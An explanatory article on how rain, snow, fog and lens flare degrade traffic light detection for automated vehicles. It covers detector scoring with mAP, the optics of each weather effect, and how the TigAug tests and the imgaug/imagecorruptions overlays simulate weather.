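# Rain, Snow, Fog and Lens Flare as Tests of Traffic Light Detectors

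## What does a traffic light detector do, and how is it scored?

Traffic light detection means finding the traffic lights in a camera image and naming the state of each: red, yellow, green, off or an arrow. Automated vehicles must do this at every intersection with signals, and rain, snow, fog or glare can badly degrade the images they use. Real bad weather is hard to schedule, so researchers often add simulated weather to ordinary road images and measure how much worse a detector does. A perturbation is a controlled change to a test image, here one that imitates weather or lens flare (stray light inside the camera's optics). Severity is the preset strength of a perturbation, from 1 to 5 in the common image-corruption library.

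In a large test, *TigAug* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that the average score of four traffic light detectors fell by 39.8% across twelve kinds of image change. How serious that drop is depends on what a detector outputs and how the score combines its mistakes.

### From pixels to signal states

The survey *Road Infrastructure Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2026) divides a traffic light detector's job into two levels, locating the signal and recognising its state. One network can do both in a single pass, and Müller and Dietmayer built a detector of this type in *Detecting Traffic Lights by Single Shot Detection* (2018).

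The detector passes an image of 2048 by 512 pixels through a convolutional neural network, a stack of filters whose values are learned from labelled examples. Each layer computes a new grid of numbers from the previous one, and the grids get coarser with depth. In the layer that worked best for Müller and Dietmayer, neighbouring cells are 16 image pixels apart, but each cell uses information from a region up to 927 pixels across. The detector needs this wide view because a small red blob might be a traffic light, a car's tail light or a reflection in a window, and only the surroundings show which it is.

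At each cell, the network starts from a set of fixed rectangles with the proportions of a traffic light, between 4 and 38 pixels wide. For each rectangle, it computes a correction to the position and size, a confidence that a traffic light is inside, and a score for each of four states (red, yellow, green, off). Several rectangles usually end up covering the same light, so a last step keeps only the most confident one in each overlapping group. The output is a short list of detections, each with a bounding box, a signal state and a confidence.

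Identifying a light's colour takes a much simpler method than finding the light. *AnchorReasoning* (2026), a dataset of unusual driving scenes, labels each light by checking which range of hues the bright pixels inside its outline fall into. These labels matched human labels for 97.81% of 11,318 lights. Yellow caused most of the errors, probably because its hue range (20 to 50, on a scale that ends at 180) overlaps the range for red and touches the range for green.

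A detector has to do all of this with very few pixels. Images in the Bosch Small Traffic Lights Dataset, one of the two datasets that Lu and colleagues used, are 1280 by 720 pixels. Dataset Ninja, a catalogue of image collections, gives the median size of a light in the training set as 8.55 by 18.93 pixels, which is less than 0.02% of the image. If a housing of that size holds three lamps, each lamp is at most about six pixels across, so the detector has only about thirty pixels from which to identify the signal's colour. Some lights in the German *DriveU Traffic Light Dataset (DTLD)* from Ulm University are five pixels wide or less.

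A detector can miss small lights if its starting rectangles are too far apart. Müller and Dietmayer calculated that the rectangles must be no more than 1.7 pixels apart to guarantee a match with a light five pixels wide. The original design spaced them 16 pixels apart in the layer Müller and Dietmayer preferred, so they placed several in each grid cell. Even then, the share of lights found kept rising with size and levelled off only at a width of about ten pixels, which is wider than the median light in the Bosch training set.

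### Why the colour needs a camera

For most objects around a vehicle, the camera has help. Lidar measures distance and shape with laser pulses, and radar measures distance and speed with radio waves. Neither measures what a signal shows. The housing and its lenses keep the same shape and position when red gives way to green, and the only thing that changes is the light coming out. Fairfield and Urmson made the point in 2011, in *Traffic Light Mapping and Detection*, after mapping more than four thousand signals for Google's automated cars: the state of a standard traffic light "can only be perceived visually". (Some signals also broadcast their state by radio, but an ordinary one does not.)

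Waymo's sixth-generation vehicles still use cameras to interpret traffic light colours, with lidar and radar providing redundancy where a camera's view is limited (Waymo, 2026). Lidar and radar can help detect a pedestrian or a parked van, because both reflect laser light and radio waves, but they cannot detect the colour of a lamp.

Simulated tests of Apollo, the open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu, support this. In *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), researchers added faults to Apollo's camera images but left the lidar working. Mist on the lens led to an average of 0.2 safety violations per run of 100 scenarios, and a change in lens brightness led to 0.5, because the lidar made up for slight visual defects. A shift in white balance, which alters colours but not outlines, led to 9.4. The violations include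 collisions, blocked traffic, speeding and unreached destinations as well as red lights run, so the count does not show how many came from misread signals. Blur led to 25 violations, so lidar does not make up for a badly degraded image either, but a colour fault can do harm even when it leaves obstacles clearly visible.

### The same task inside a driving system

A vehicle also has to know which signals apply to it. According to *Enhancing LLM-based Autonomous Driving with Modular Traffic Light and Sign Recognition* (2025), a common strategy is to take the positions of lights from a detailed map and project them into the image. Apollo and Autoware, another open-source driving system, start this way.

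According to *Traffic Light Perception*, the documentation for Apollo 2.0, the map stores four corner points for every signal. Apollo uses the vehicle's position to compute where those points should appear in the images from two cameras. A telephoto camera makes distant lights large but loses them on bends and at close range, and a wide-angle camera covers those cases. Apollo picks the longest lens that has all the expected lights in view.

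The projected rectangle can be well away from the real signal, because the map, the vehicle's position and the camera calibration all contain errors. Apollo therefore crops a larger region around it, and a first network searches that region for the actual box. A second network assigns the box four probabilities, for red, yellow, green and black. If the first network finds no light, the second does not run and the output is "unknown". If none of the four probabilities is high enough, the output is "black", which is also Apollo's label for a signal that is not working.

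That double use is awkward because a dead signal has its own traffic rule. When a power outage darkened much of San Francisco, Waymo's vehicles crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in one day. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company designed them to treat such signals as four-way stops. A signal behind thick fog may look just as dark to a camera, but it may be showing red to one road and green to the other.

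Autoware's *Perception component reference implementation design* describes a similar outline for version 2.0.0. The map supplies a rough region, which Autoware enlarges to allow for calibration error and vibration. The YOLOX detector then finds the exact box, and a classifier identifies the colour and any arrow. The classifier returns "unknown" with a confidence of zero when it receives no box, or when the region is so bright that it counts as backlit. Autoware reports that the classifier is more than 99.7% accurate on 10,000 test images of Japanese vehicle signals, but this figure applies only when the crop already contains the light. Further stages compare several cameras, check for obstructions and receive radio signals.

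Lu and colleagues tested four general-purpose detectors (YOLOv5, YOLOX, Faster R-CNN and SSD) that receive an image and no map. A system with a map can report a mapped light as "unknown" when it fails to detect it, but these detectors return the same empty list whether they miss a red light or the road has no signals.

### Counting the mistakes

To score a detector, evaluators compare its list with boxes and states that people have marked by hand. They first need a measure of how well two boxes agree. The usual one is overlap, or intersection over union (IoU):

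overlap = area that both boxes share / total area that the two boxes cover

Intersection over union (IoU) is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. It runs from 0 for boxes that do not overlap to 1 for identical boxes. Suppose the true box is 10 pixels wide and 25 high, and the detector's box is the same size but 3 pixels to one side. The boxes share 7 × 25 = 175 square pixels and together cover 250 + 250 − 175 = 325, so their IoU is 175/325, or about 0.54.

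A detection counts as correct, a true positive, if its state is right and its overlap with a real light exceeds a chosen threshold, often 0.50. Each real light can justify only one detection. A false positive is a detection that matches no real light, or gives a real light the wrong state. A false negative is a light that is present but not detected. Two ratios follow:

precision = true positives / all detections

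recall = true positives / all real lights

If there are 100 lights and a detector reports 90, of which 81 are correct, its precision is 0.90 and its recall 0.81. Both depend on how much confidence the evaluator requires before accepting a detection. A stricter cut-off usually raises precision and lowers recall.

Mean average precision, or mAP, does not depend on a choice of confidence cut-off. *TIDE* (Bolya, Foley and colleagues, 2020) sets out the calculation. For one state, say red, the evaluator sorts all detections in the test set from most to least confident and recomputes precision and recall after each one. The area under the resulting precision-recall curve is the average precision for red. The mean over all the states is the mAP at that overlap threshold. Evaluators now routinely repeat this at ten overlap thresholds, from 0.50 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05, and average the results as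 standard practice. Lu and colleagues score their detectors this way.

The box with an overlap of 0.54 passes the first of those thresholds and fails the other nine. At each of those nine, it counts as a false positive, and the light it was meant to detect goes unmatched, which also lowers recall.

### What a lower score can mean

Three hypothetical detectors, each with a single flaw, are tested on 100 red and 100 green lights, each 10 by 25 pixels. Detector A finds every light and labels every state correctly, but draws each box 3 pixels too far to one side. Its mAP is 1.0 at the 0.50 threshold and 0 at the rest, so its final score is 0.10. Detector B draws perfect boxes but misses half the lights of each colour, and scores 0.50. Detector C finds every light and draws perfect boxes, but labels ten of the red lights green. It scores between about 0.90 and 0.95, depending on the confidence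 scores it gave those ten lights.

For driving, the ranking is nearly reversed. A's shifted boxes would hardly matter, because a driving system needs the state of the signal far more than the exact edges of its housing, whereas C would send the vehicle through one red light in ten.

Real detectors mix these flaws, but their scores are sensitive to small shifts in the boxes. Borji (2022), in *Sensitivity of Average Precision to Bounding Box Perturbations*, took the output of a standard detector on everyday photographs and moved each box by one pixel in a random direction. The ten-threshold mAP fell by 8.4%, and by 23.1% for small objects, meaning those under 1,024 pixels in area. With the threshold fixed at 0.50, the overall fall was only 1.5%. García-Escalante, Fuentes-Aguilar and colleagues (2024), in *Width, height, and area of the TLs from the BSTLD*, found that most of the lights in the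 Bosch dataset are small by the same standard. So if a detector's score falls under simulated rain, part of the fall could come from boxes that shift by a pixel or two around lights the detector still finds and reads correctly.

Papers on traffic lights often avoid the strict thresholds for this reason. *Small, but important* (2023) uses only the 0.50 threshold for its main measure, following several earlier papers, and Müller and Dietmayer also report results at 0.30 because small lights rarely reach a high overlap. An mAP from one of these papers is not comparable with one from *TigAug*, even on the same images.

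A fall in mAP can mean that the detector missed a light, gave it the wrong colour or put the box slightly out of place, and the cause cannot be identified from mAP alone. Bolya and colleagues wrote software that sorts errors into six types (wrong class, poor location, both at once, duplicate, background taken for an object, and missed object) and estimates how much of the lost score each type accounts for.

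A correct box and colour can still mislead a vehicle, since a green arrow for the left lane does not permit driving straight on. In *One Perception, All Maneuvers*, Zou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) therefore score each possible manoeuvre. They count a "false-go" when the model predicts that a movement is allowed but the signal forbids it, and treat this as more dangerous than the opposite error, a "false-stop". Two of the standard image networks they compared tied at 0.8554 on a combined accuracy score, but one gave a false-go in 26.5% of the cases where the correct answer was stop and the other in 22.1%.

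The danger of a missed light depends partly on the rest of the vehicle. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) discusses a detector that mostly erred by missing lights and seldom confused red with green. Its errors were far more common at long range. A vehicle that knows where to expect a signal might handle a missed light safely by assuming it is red. That assumption doesn't help when the detector confidently reports a red light as green, and the document suggests a separate safety claim for how often this happens.

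## How do rain, snow, fog and stray light hide a signal from a camera?

Light from a traffic lamp passes through the signal's own lens, tens of metres of air, a windshield or camera cover, and the camera's lens before it reaches the image sensor. Weather can interfere at each stage, with different results. Snow stuck to the signal can hide a lamp for hours, while a passing snowflake hides it for about one video frame. Fog dims distant lamps more than near ones, but a raindrop on the windshield blurs both.

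### Snow on the signal head

Most signals now use light-emitting diodes (LEDs), which need far less electricity than the incandescent bulbs they replaced and so give off less heat to melt snow. In *LED Traffic Signals in Snowy Areas*, Morita, Nakayasu and Munezawa (2002) compared the two in a cold laboratory in Japan, blowing artificial snow at each signal for an hour at a time. The LED lamps used 12 to 16 watts and the bulbs 60 to 70. With the air at −5 or −10 °C, the bulb's lens stayed at 5 °C or warmer in every test, while the LED's lens never got above −4 °C.

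Transport agencies disagree about how much of an LED's energy becomes light. Utah Department of Transportation's *Innovating Winter Driving Safety with Signal Heat Tape* (2024) says almost 100% becomes visible light. Cai, Schrock and Fitzsimmons (2022), in *Self-de-icing LED Signal*, a report for the Kansas transport department, estimate that 70–80% becomes heat. Their figure comes from 2008 and newer LEDs waste less, but no LED turns close to 100% of its energy into light. An LED also warms its lens less than a hot filament does, partly because the filament radiates infrared forward through the lens, while the LED loses most of its heat through its back, into the circuit board and housing.

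The visor above each lens shades it from low sun, which can make an unlit lamp look lit. In calm weather the visor also keeps snow off the lens, but in wind, air slows down under the visor and drops its snow on the lens. Morita and colleagues found almost no snow on any lens at wind speeds up to 2 m/s. At 4.5 m/s or more, snow covered nearly the whole lens of both the LED and the bulb signal. In the windiest test at −10 °C, the bulb signal collected more snow by weight than the LED signal (429 grams against 298) because of a ledge below its lens. The bulb's main advantage was its warmth, which later made the snow slip. Morita and colleagues therefore concluded that a bulb would clear soon after the storm, whereas an LED could stay covered for a long time.

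Incandescent traffic lights had less trouble with snow than LEDs, but snow could still cover them. Noyce (2014), in *Traffic Signal LED Module Specification Workshop and Informational Report for Snow Conditions*, found that some traffic engineers had seen partly covered bulb signals in heavy storms, and snow on bulbs that had been unlit for long periods. Stark (2026), in *LED Traffic Lights Have A Winter Problem The Old Bulbs Never Did*, instead describes snow build-up as a problem that incandescent lights never had.

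Noyce collected weather records for 12 storms in the United States and Canada that had covered LED signals. All 12 had sustained winds of at least 10 miles per hour (about 4.5 m/s), the speed at which the Japanese lenses became covered. The air was always within about 1 °C of freezing, when snow is wet and sticks easily. Two of the storms affected every intersection with signals in Green Bay, Wisconsin, more than a hundred each time. Meteorologists told Noyce that they could identify storms that would not cover signals, but could not predict exactly which of the others would.

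The best-known crash at a snow-covered signal happened in Oswego, Illinois, in April 2009. A pickup driver went past a red light obscured by snow and hit a car turning left, killing its driver and injuring four other people, according to the Star-Bulletin's *Energy-saving stoplights endanger drivers* (2010). In *Energy-efficient traffic lights can't melt snow*, Ramde (2009) reported for the Associated Press that the car's driver had seen a green light and that officials knew of dozens of similar collisions in other cold states. The Daily Herald reported four crashes in about three hours at snow-covered signals in Batavia, Illinois. One driver there could not see the colour, followed the vehicle in front and ran a red light.

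These reports show that covered signals contribute to crashes, but not how often. Roads are also slippery in such storms, and none of the reports compares crash rates at covered and clear signals. Utah's transport department attributes at least one fatal crash to a covered signal but gives no place or date, so this could be the same crash as the one in Oswego.

Traffic experts told Ramde that deaths were rare because drivers know to treat an obscured signal as a stop sign. That rule works best if everyone at the intersection follows it. *Self De-Icing LED Signals* (2022), from California's transport department, Caltrans, notes that wind often leaves the signals covered on only one or two approaches. Drivers on the other roads still see a normal green and have no reason to stop. An automated vehicle that treats a dark signal as a four-way stop would face the same danger.

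Workers usually clear snow from signals with a long brush, which puts them in traffic or in a bucket truck during a storm. Highway agencies have also tried a sloping clear cover for the lens and a visor with a vent that directs wind across it. Green Bay found that both helped but neither kept the lenses completely clear. Morita and colleagues had more success in the laboratory with a V-shaped plate that guides wind down and to the sides. An improved version collected 62 grams of snow in conditions where a bare LED signal collected about 300 grams. The plate was no warmer than the air, though, so any snow that stuck to it would stay there.

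Heating is the other approach. Noyce reported that early heating elements failed to clear the lens and sometimes discoloured or deformed it, and found no remedy that was completely effective. Utah has since put heat tape under the visors at more than 140 intersections. Operators use weather forecasts to switch it on remotely only where a storm is due. Utah's transport department reports that the signals are more visible, but gives no before-and-after crash figures. Vaglia (2024) reported in *Roads department trials new traffic light technology* that Macomb County, Michigan, fitted heaters to half the signals at three intersections.

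Cai and colleagues instead redirected the heat that LEDs already produce. They spread 96 small LEDs over an aluminium plate just behind the lens and insulated the back of the plate so the heat goes forward. A sensor switches the lamp to full power at 4 °C and below. They reported no sign of snow or ice on the lenses at their first test site, in Lawrence, Kansas, where the signals had been running since 2019. They hold patents on the design and founded a company to sell it, so an independent trial would be stronger evidence.

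A snow-covered lamp is the hardest case to fix, because a better sensor or a cleaner windshield cannot recover light that the snow blocks at the signal. A thin layer of snow may let a dull glow through, and a partial covering may leave only a crescent of colour. Snow also turns a dark housing white, which removes the outline that helps a detector tell a signal from a tail light. A test image with flakes drawn in front of a clean signal does not reproduce these effects.

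### How fog dims a lamp

Fog consists of water droplets about a hundredth of a millimetre across. They absorb very little visible light but scatter a great deal of it, so light that set out towards the camera goes elsewhere. Each metre of fog removes the same fraction of what is left, and the loss is therefore exponential:

t = exp(−βd)

Here t is the transmission, the share of the lamp's light that reaches the camera without being scattered or absorbed. The distance in metres is d, and β measures how much light the fog removes per metre.

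Weather services report fog as a distance, so β has to be calculated from that distance. The meteorological optical range is the length of air that cuts a beam of light to 5% of its original strength. Most weather stations now measure it automatically, according to the Met Office's *How we measure visibility*. Setting t to 0.05 in the formula gives β = ln(20) / range, or about 3 divided by the range. The World Meteorological Organization's *Measurement of Visibility* gives the derivation.

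In fog with a range of 100 m, β is 0.03 per metre. The transmission is exp(−1.5) = 0.22 at 50 m and exp(−3) = 0.05 at 100 m, which is less than a quarter as much.

A vehicle has to recognise a red light while it still has room to stop. At 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), it travels 13.9 m during a one-second reaction time. Braking at 3.5 m/s² then takes 13.9² / (2 × 3.5) = 27.6 m, for a total of about 41 m. The table gives the transmission at that distance and at two longer ones.

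| Optical range | t at 41 m | t at 50 m | t at 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 m | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.22 |
| 100 m | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| 50 m | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.002 |

In the 100 m fog, 29% of the lamp's light still reaches a camera 41 m away. The margin is often smaller because many signals hang on the far side of the intersection. If the lamp is 15 m beyond the stop line, the camera has to read it from 56 m, where 18% of the light arrives. Snow on the road also lengthens the braking distance, to 62 m at a deceleration of 2 m/s².

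Fog also changes what surrounds the lamp, so none of these numbers is a limit below which a camera fails. A lamp at 18% of its normal brightness may still be easy to detect at night but hard to detect by day.

### Airlight, and why lamps outlast objects

Fog scatters light into the camera as well as out of its path. This added light, from the sky, street lamps or the vehicle's own headlights, is the airlight. In evenly lit fog, a simple formula combines the two effects:

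brightness in the image = t × brightness of the object + (1 − t) × brightness of the fog

When fog transmits 22% of the light from an object to a camera, it also adds scattered light, called airlight, equal to 78% of the fog's full brightness. Most of this airlight comes from nearby. In fog with a visual range of 100 m, half of the airlight from a very long path comes from the first 23 m, so a driver who switches to high beams often sees less.

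Koschmieder's law follows from the formula. It concerns objects that are visible by reflected light, such as a pole, a tree or the housing of a signal. Contrast is the difference between the object's brightness and the background's, divided by the background's. If the background is the foggy horizon, the airlight terms cancel and the contrast shrinks by exactly the transmission:

C = C₀ × exp(−βd)

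A black housing against the sky has a contrast of −1 up close. In the same 100 m fog, the contrast weakens to −0.22 at 50 m and −0.05 at 100 m, which is about where a person can no longer recognise a dark object.

A lamp makes its own light, so Allard's law applies instead. The light that reaches an observer from a small source of intensity I is:

E = I × exp(−βd) / d²

The d² term accounts for the spreading of light, which happens even in clear air. Moving from 50 to 100 m cuts the light by a factor of 4 in clear air and by about 18 in the 100 m fog. Whether the lamp is visible also depends on the faintest light the observer can detect, which varies with the surroundings. A person who can detect a millionth of a lux on a dark road could see a 200-candela lamp from about 265 m, far beyond the optical range. Against bright daytime fog, the same person might need a thousandth of a lux and would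 lose sight of the lamp at about 100 m. For this reason, WMO warns that the distance at which a light is visible at night has no simple relation to the optical range.

For a camera, the law's d² term affects pixel brightness only once the lamp's image is smaller than a pixel. While the image spans several pixels, a greater distance makes it cover fewer pixels but does not make each one darker, apart from the loss to fog. The lamps in the Bosch dataset are typically about six pixels across, so fog affects them mainly by reducing transmission and adding airlight.

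Airlight also washes out colour. Suppose a red lamp is four times as bright as the fog in the camera's red channel and a fifth as bright as the fog in the green channel, giving a red-to-green ratio of 20 to 1. At a transmission of 0.22, the ratio falls to about 2 to 1, and at 0.05 it falls to 1.2 to 1. Fog droplets scatter all visible colours almost equally, so grey fog turns red into a pale pink rather than green, but sensor noise can easily distort that pink.

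At night there is less airlight, and a halo appears around the lamp instead. The droplets are much wider than a wavelength of light, so they deflect most of it by only a few degrees. Some light that would have missed the camera therefore reaches it from slightly to one side of the lamp, forming the halo. Allard's law describes only the direct beam, so it treats this light as lost. A halo can help a detector by enlarging the patch of colour, but it can also blur an arrow into a disc or hide the edges of the housing that a bounding box should follow. Simulators that use only the transmission and airlight formula leave the halo out.

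### Streaks and flakes

Rain and snow also scatter light, but their particles are far fewer and larger than fog droplets. WMO notes that the relation between transmission and optical range holds for fog droplets but needs more care in rain or snow. The average effect of millions of tiny droplets barely changes from one moment to the next, but when a few large drops or flakes are close to the camera, the position of each one matters.

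Whether a single particle can hide a lamp depends on the size and distance of both. A lamp 30 cm across at 50 m looks as wide as a snowflake 1 cm across at 1.7 m, so any flake of that size nearer than 1.7 m can cover the whole lamp. If the vehicle is stationary, a flake falling at 1 m/s passes the lamp in about a fiftieth of a second, less than the time between frames in ordinary video, so the next frame will probably show the lamp again. A system that compares frames benefits from this, unlike a detector that looks at one image at a time.

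A raindrop 2 mm across would have to be within about 33 cm of the camera to cover the same lamp, and it would be gone much sooner. It falls at about 6 m/s, so it passes its own width in a third of a millisecond. During an exposure of a hundredth of a second, it leaves a streak 6 cm long but blocks any one point for only about 3% of the time. Falling rain therefore hides lamps poorly. The streaks are visible mainly because each drop bends light from a wide area of sky towards the camera, which makes the drop brighter than a dark background.

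Distant raindrops and snowflakes are too small for a camera to distinguish, and together they act like thin fog. Heavy snow therefore steadily reduces contrast, while the nearest flakes suddenly block parts of the view. Fog varies much less from frame to frame, so a lamp that is too faint to detect in one frame will be about as faint in the next, until the vehicle gets closer.

### Drops on the glass

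A raindrop can do much more harm on the windshield or camera cover than in the air. A drop 3 mm across on glass 5 cm from the camera looks ten times as wide as the lamp at 50 m. It can cover the entire signal and much of the scene around it, and it may stay there until the airflow or a wiper removes it, though wipers do not reach a camera on the roof.

A raindrop on the glass in front of the camera acts as a small, strong lens because its surface is curved. It bends light from the signal onto the wrong part of the sensor, and light from the sky, the road or another vehicle arrives in its place. The camera focuses on distant objects, so the drop appears as a blurred patch. If the drop is smaller than the opening of the camera's lens, some of the signal's light still gets past it, and the lamp looks fainter and blurred but does not disappear. At night, a drop can also spread the red of a brake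 light over a large area, producing a red patch where there is no signal.

Many small drops, from condensation or spray, each scatter a little light and together soften every edge in the image. This can look like fog, but fog affects distant objects most, while a misted windshield blurs a signal at 10 m as much as one at 100 m.

The effect of raindrops on glass is difficult to reproduce because it depends on the drops' exact shapes and the whole scene around the vehicle. *Development of An Effective Corruption-Related Scenario-Based Testing Approach for Robustness Verification* (2023) notes that vehicle simulators could not yet fully replicate how raindrops affect a camera behind a windshield.

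### Stray light inside the lens

Lens flare comes from a bright source in or near the camera's view, so it can occur even in clear weather. The source is usually a low sun or oncoming headlights. Wet roads add to the problem by reflecting both.

Some light from a bright source scatters off dust, scratches and the inner walls of the lens, then spreads across the sensor as haze. Like airlight, this haze adds brightness everywhere and lowers contrast. But it does not dim the signal's lamp, and its strength depends on the position of the bright source, not the distance to the signal. Salt or a film of dirt on the windshield makes the haze worse.

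Ghost spots come from reflections between glass surfaces in the lens. A ray that reflects off one surface travels back towards the scene, and a second reflection sends it forward again to the sensor, where it forms a spot in the wrong place. A lens made of six separate pieces of glass has 12 surfaces, and any two of them can form a ghost, which gives 66 pairs. Anti-reflection coatings make each ghost very weak. If each coated surface reflects 0.5% of the light that hits it, two reflections leave one part in 40,000 of the light.

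Even when the sun is fairly low, its disc is very roughly 100,000 times as bright as a lit signal lens of the same apparent size, so a ghost as sharp as the sun's own image would be about two and a half times as bright as the signal. Most ghosts are out of focus and fainter than this, but some are small, round and strongly coloured, because coatings reflect some colours more than others. A red or green ghost can look very much like a signal lamp, but it shifts with the angle of the sun as the vehicle turns, while a real signal stays fixed to its pole.

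Finally, bright light can saturate the sensor. Each pixel has a maximum value, and once it reaches that value, more light does not change it. If the sun saturates the pixels around a signal, the lamp disappears into a white area. A shorter exposure can prevent this, but it may leave the lamp too dark to recognise.

A lamp can also saturate the pixels that record it, especially at night, when exposures are long. Suppose a red lamp produces ten times as much signal in the red channel as in the green, and almost none in the blue. If the exposure is ten times longer than the red channel needs to reach its maximum, the green channel reaches its maximum too. Red and green at full strength make yellow, so the centre of the lamp appears yellow in the image and only its dimmer edge is still red.

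## How are weather effects drawn onto ordinary test images?

The easiest way to imitate weather is to edit the pixels of a traffic light photograph taken in ordinary conditions. The signal stays in the same place and shows the same colour, so the boxes and states that people marked on the original still apply. Lu and colleagues did this to the Bosch images and to LISA, a second dataset made from video recorded in California. Their software averaged 0.88 seconds per image across all twelve kinds of change.

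The four effects treated as weather are rain, snow, fog and lens flare. All four are overlays, which are perturbations that software draws on the flat image without using any information about distance.

The effects are easy to compare by working through the arithmetic for one pixel. A pixel stores the strengths of red, green and blue, which can be written on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose a red lamp has the values (0.95, 0.15, 0.10) and the dark housing around it has 0.10 in all three. The lamp's red value is 0.85 higher than the housing's, so the lamp stands out clearly. It is also more than six times the lamp's green value, so the colour is easy to identify.

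### Rain

For rain, Lu and colleagues used imgaug, an open-source Python library for altering images. Its rain function adds one to three layers of drops. For each layer, it starts with a black grid slightly smaller than the photograph and turns between 3% and 14% of the cells into bright specks at random. It enlarges the grid to the size of the photograph, which enlarges the specks too, and then smears them along a line within 15 degrees of vertical. The smeared specks serve as a mask that controls how much light grey to mix into each pixel:

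new value = (1 − a) × old value + a × grey

Here a is the opacity of the rain at that pixel, which is 1.3 times the brightness of the mask, capped at 1. The grey is about 0.94. The formula for the grey can give darker values, but only when the mask is almost black along the top edge of the image, which would hardly ever happen with *TigAug*'s settings.

Lu and colleagues set drop_size to a range of 0.1 to 0.2 and speed to a range of 0.2 to 0.3. The function picks a random value from each range for every layer.

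The drop_size setting determines how much smaller the starting grid is than the photograph. At 0.2, the grid has 80% of the photograph's width and height, so each speck grows to 1.25 pixels across when the function enlarges the grid. At 0.1, it grows to 1.11 pixels. A higher drop_size therefore makes larger drops. The library's documentation states the opposite, but it also recommends raising drop_size to this range for large images, which makes sense only if higher values make larger drops. At both settings, the drops are much narrower than a six-pixel lamp.

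The speed setting has a much larger effect. Lu and colleagues describe it as controlling the density of the raindrops, but in the code it controls the length of the smear:

smear length = speed × longest side of the image

The rain function sets the density separately, at the 3% to 14% already mentioned. On a 1,280-pixel-wide Bosch image, speeds of 0.2 to 0.3 give smears of 256 to 384 pixels, which is 13 to 20 times the height of the median light in the Bosch training set. The longest smears cover more than half the height of the image. The default speeds in imgaug are 0.04 to 0.20, so *TigAug*'s range starts where the default range ends. The imgaug documentation suggests speeds as high as 0.3 only for images about 128 pixels wide, where the smear would be 38 pixels long.

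Real raindrops leave streaks that long only if they are very close to the camera. If the 1,280 pixels cover a view 50 degrees wide and a drop falls 6 cm during the exposure, the drop must be about 21 cm from the camera to leave a 384-pixel streak, or about 32 cm away to leave a 256-pixel streak. Most drops in a real shower are farther away and leave shorter streaks, whereas all the drops in one simulated layer have the same smear length.

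A long smear also makes the streaks faint, because smearing replaces each pixel of the mask with an average along a line. With a smear of 320 pixels and a density of 8%, the line crosses about 26 speck pixels, give or take 5. If the specks are pure white, the mask is at about 8% of full brightness almost everywhere, and the opacity is about 10%. The streaks differ from their surroundings by only about 2 percentage points, so the layer looks more like a thin veil than separate drops.

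At an opacity of 10%, the lamp pixel becomes (0.95, 0.23, 0.18) and the housing rises to 0.18. The difference in red between them falls from 0.85 to 0.77, and three such layers would reduce it to 0.62. Lu and colleagues test weather partly because a raindrop or snowflake might block the lamp, but by this arithmetic their simulated rain almost never does. Such a layer still imitates distant rain reasonably well, since distant rain acts like thin fog, but real rain would obscure a near signal less than a far one.

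### Which fog and which snow?

Lu and colleagues set the severity to 2 for both fog and snow. They do not name the functions they used, and imgaug has two sets.

The fog and snow functions in the same imgaug module as the rain function have no severity setting. The fog function blends in a nearly white cloud layer whose opacity varies at random from about 29% to 100%. A second imgaug module has fog and snow functions with severities from 1 to 5, so *TigAug* almost certainly uses those.

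The second module passes the image to a separate package, *imagecorruptions*, which extends code by Dan Hendrycks to images of any size, according to its page on PyPI, the public catalogue of Python software. Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich wrote the original code for ImageNet-C, a benchmark that applies standard kinds of damage to everyday photographs. The formulas and the numbers that set each severity level also appear in yamle, a machine-learning library with an adapted copy of the code.

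### Fog as a cloud pattern

The fog function first generates a cloud pattern, a grey image with soft light and dark patches. It assigns values to a few widely spaced points, then fills in each point midway between them with the average of its neighbours plus a random amount. It repeats this until every pixel has a value, halving the spacing each time. At severity 2, it also cuts the limit on the random amount to a quarter each time. The function then rescales the pattern so that its darkest point is 0 and its brightest is 1.

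It then adds the pattern to the photograph and scales the sum down so that it fits the original range of brightness:

new value = (old value + c × cloud) × M / (M + c)

M is the brightest value in the photograph, usually 1 in daylight. At severity 2, the strength c is 2, so when M = 1 the new value is one third of the old value plus two thirds of the cloud value.

Where the cloud value is 0.5, the lamp's red value becomes (0.95 + 1) / 3 = 0.65. The lamp pixel becomes about (0.65, 0.38, 0.37), a dull pink, and the housing's red value rises from 0.10 to 0.37. The difference in red between the lamp and the housing falls from 0.85 to 0.28, and the lamp's red value is only 1.7 times its green value.

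This has the same form as the formula for real fog, in which the image combines a share t of the object's brightness with a share 1 − t of the fog's. The overlay in effect sets the transmission t to one third for every pixel, whatever the distance. Real fog that transmitted one third of the light from a signal 20 m away would have an optical range of about 55 m. For a signal 100 m away, the range would be about 270 m. Severity 2 therefore does not correspond to any one density of fog, and in a photograph with signals at different distances it imitates a different density for each.

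The patches are also unrealistic because they differ only in brightness. In real daytime fog, a thicker patch adds more airlight and also removes more contrast. Where the cloud value is 0, the overlay acts like a fog that blocks two thirds of the light and adds none, so the lamp darkens to (0.32, 0.05, 0.03) and the housing to 0.03. Where the value is 1, the lamp becomes (0.98, 0.72, 0.70) and the housing 0.70. The difference in red between lamp and housing is 0.28 in both places.

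The strength of the fog also depends on M, which can come from a part of the image unrelated to the signal. In a dim photograph whose brightest pixel is 0.7, the same severity keeps 26% of the original differences rather than 33%. A single bright headlight would bring the figure back to 33%.

### Snow as white paint and streaks

The snow function first whitens the photograph. It calculates a grey level g for each pixel, a weighted average of red, green and blue that gives the most weight to green. From this it makes a bright value w = 1.5g + 0.5. At severity 2, it mixes the two:

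new value = 0.7 × old value + 0.3 × w

If a channel's old value is larger than w, the function uses the old value instead. The lamp's grey level is 0.38, so w is 1.08 and the pixel becomes about (0.99, 0.43, 0.39). The housing rises to 0.27, so the lamp and housing now differ by 0.72 in red.

The whitening fades colour but can increase the contrast between grey surfaces. The gap between the lamp's red and green values shrinks by 30%, from 0.80 to 0.56. A grey surface's new value is 1.15 times its old value plus 0.15, so differences between grey surfaces grow by 15%. This holds only for starting values up to about 0.74, above which surfaces become pure white. A dark housing may therefore be easier to distinguish from a grey building in the simulated snow than in the original photograph, whereas real falling snow reduces contrast.

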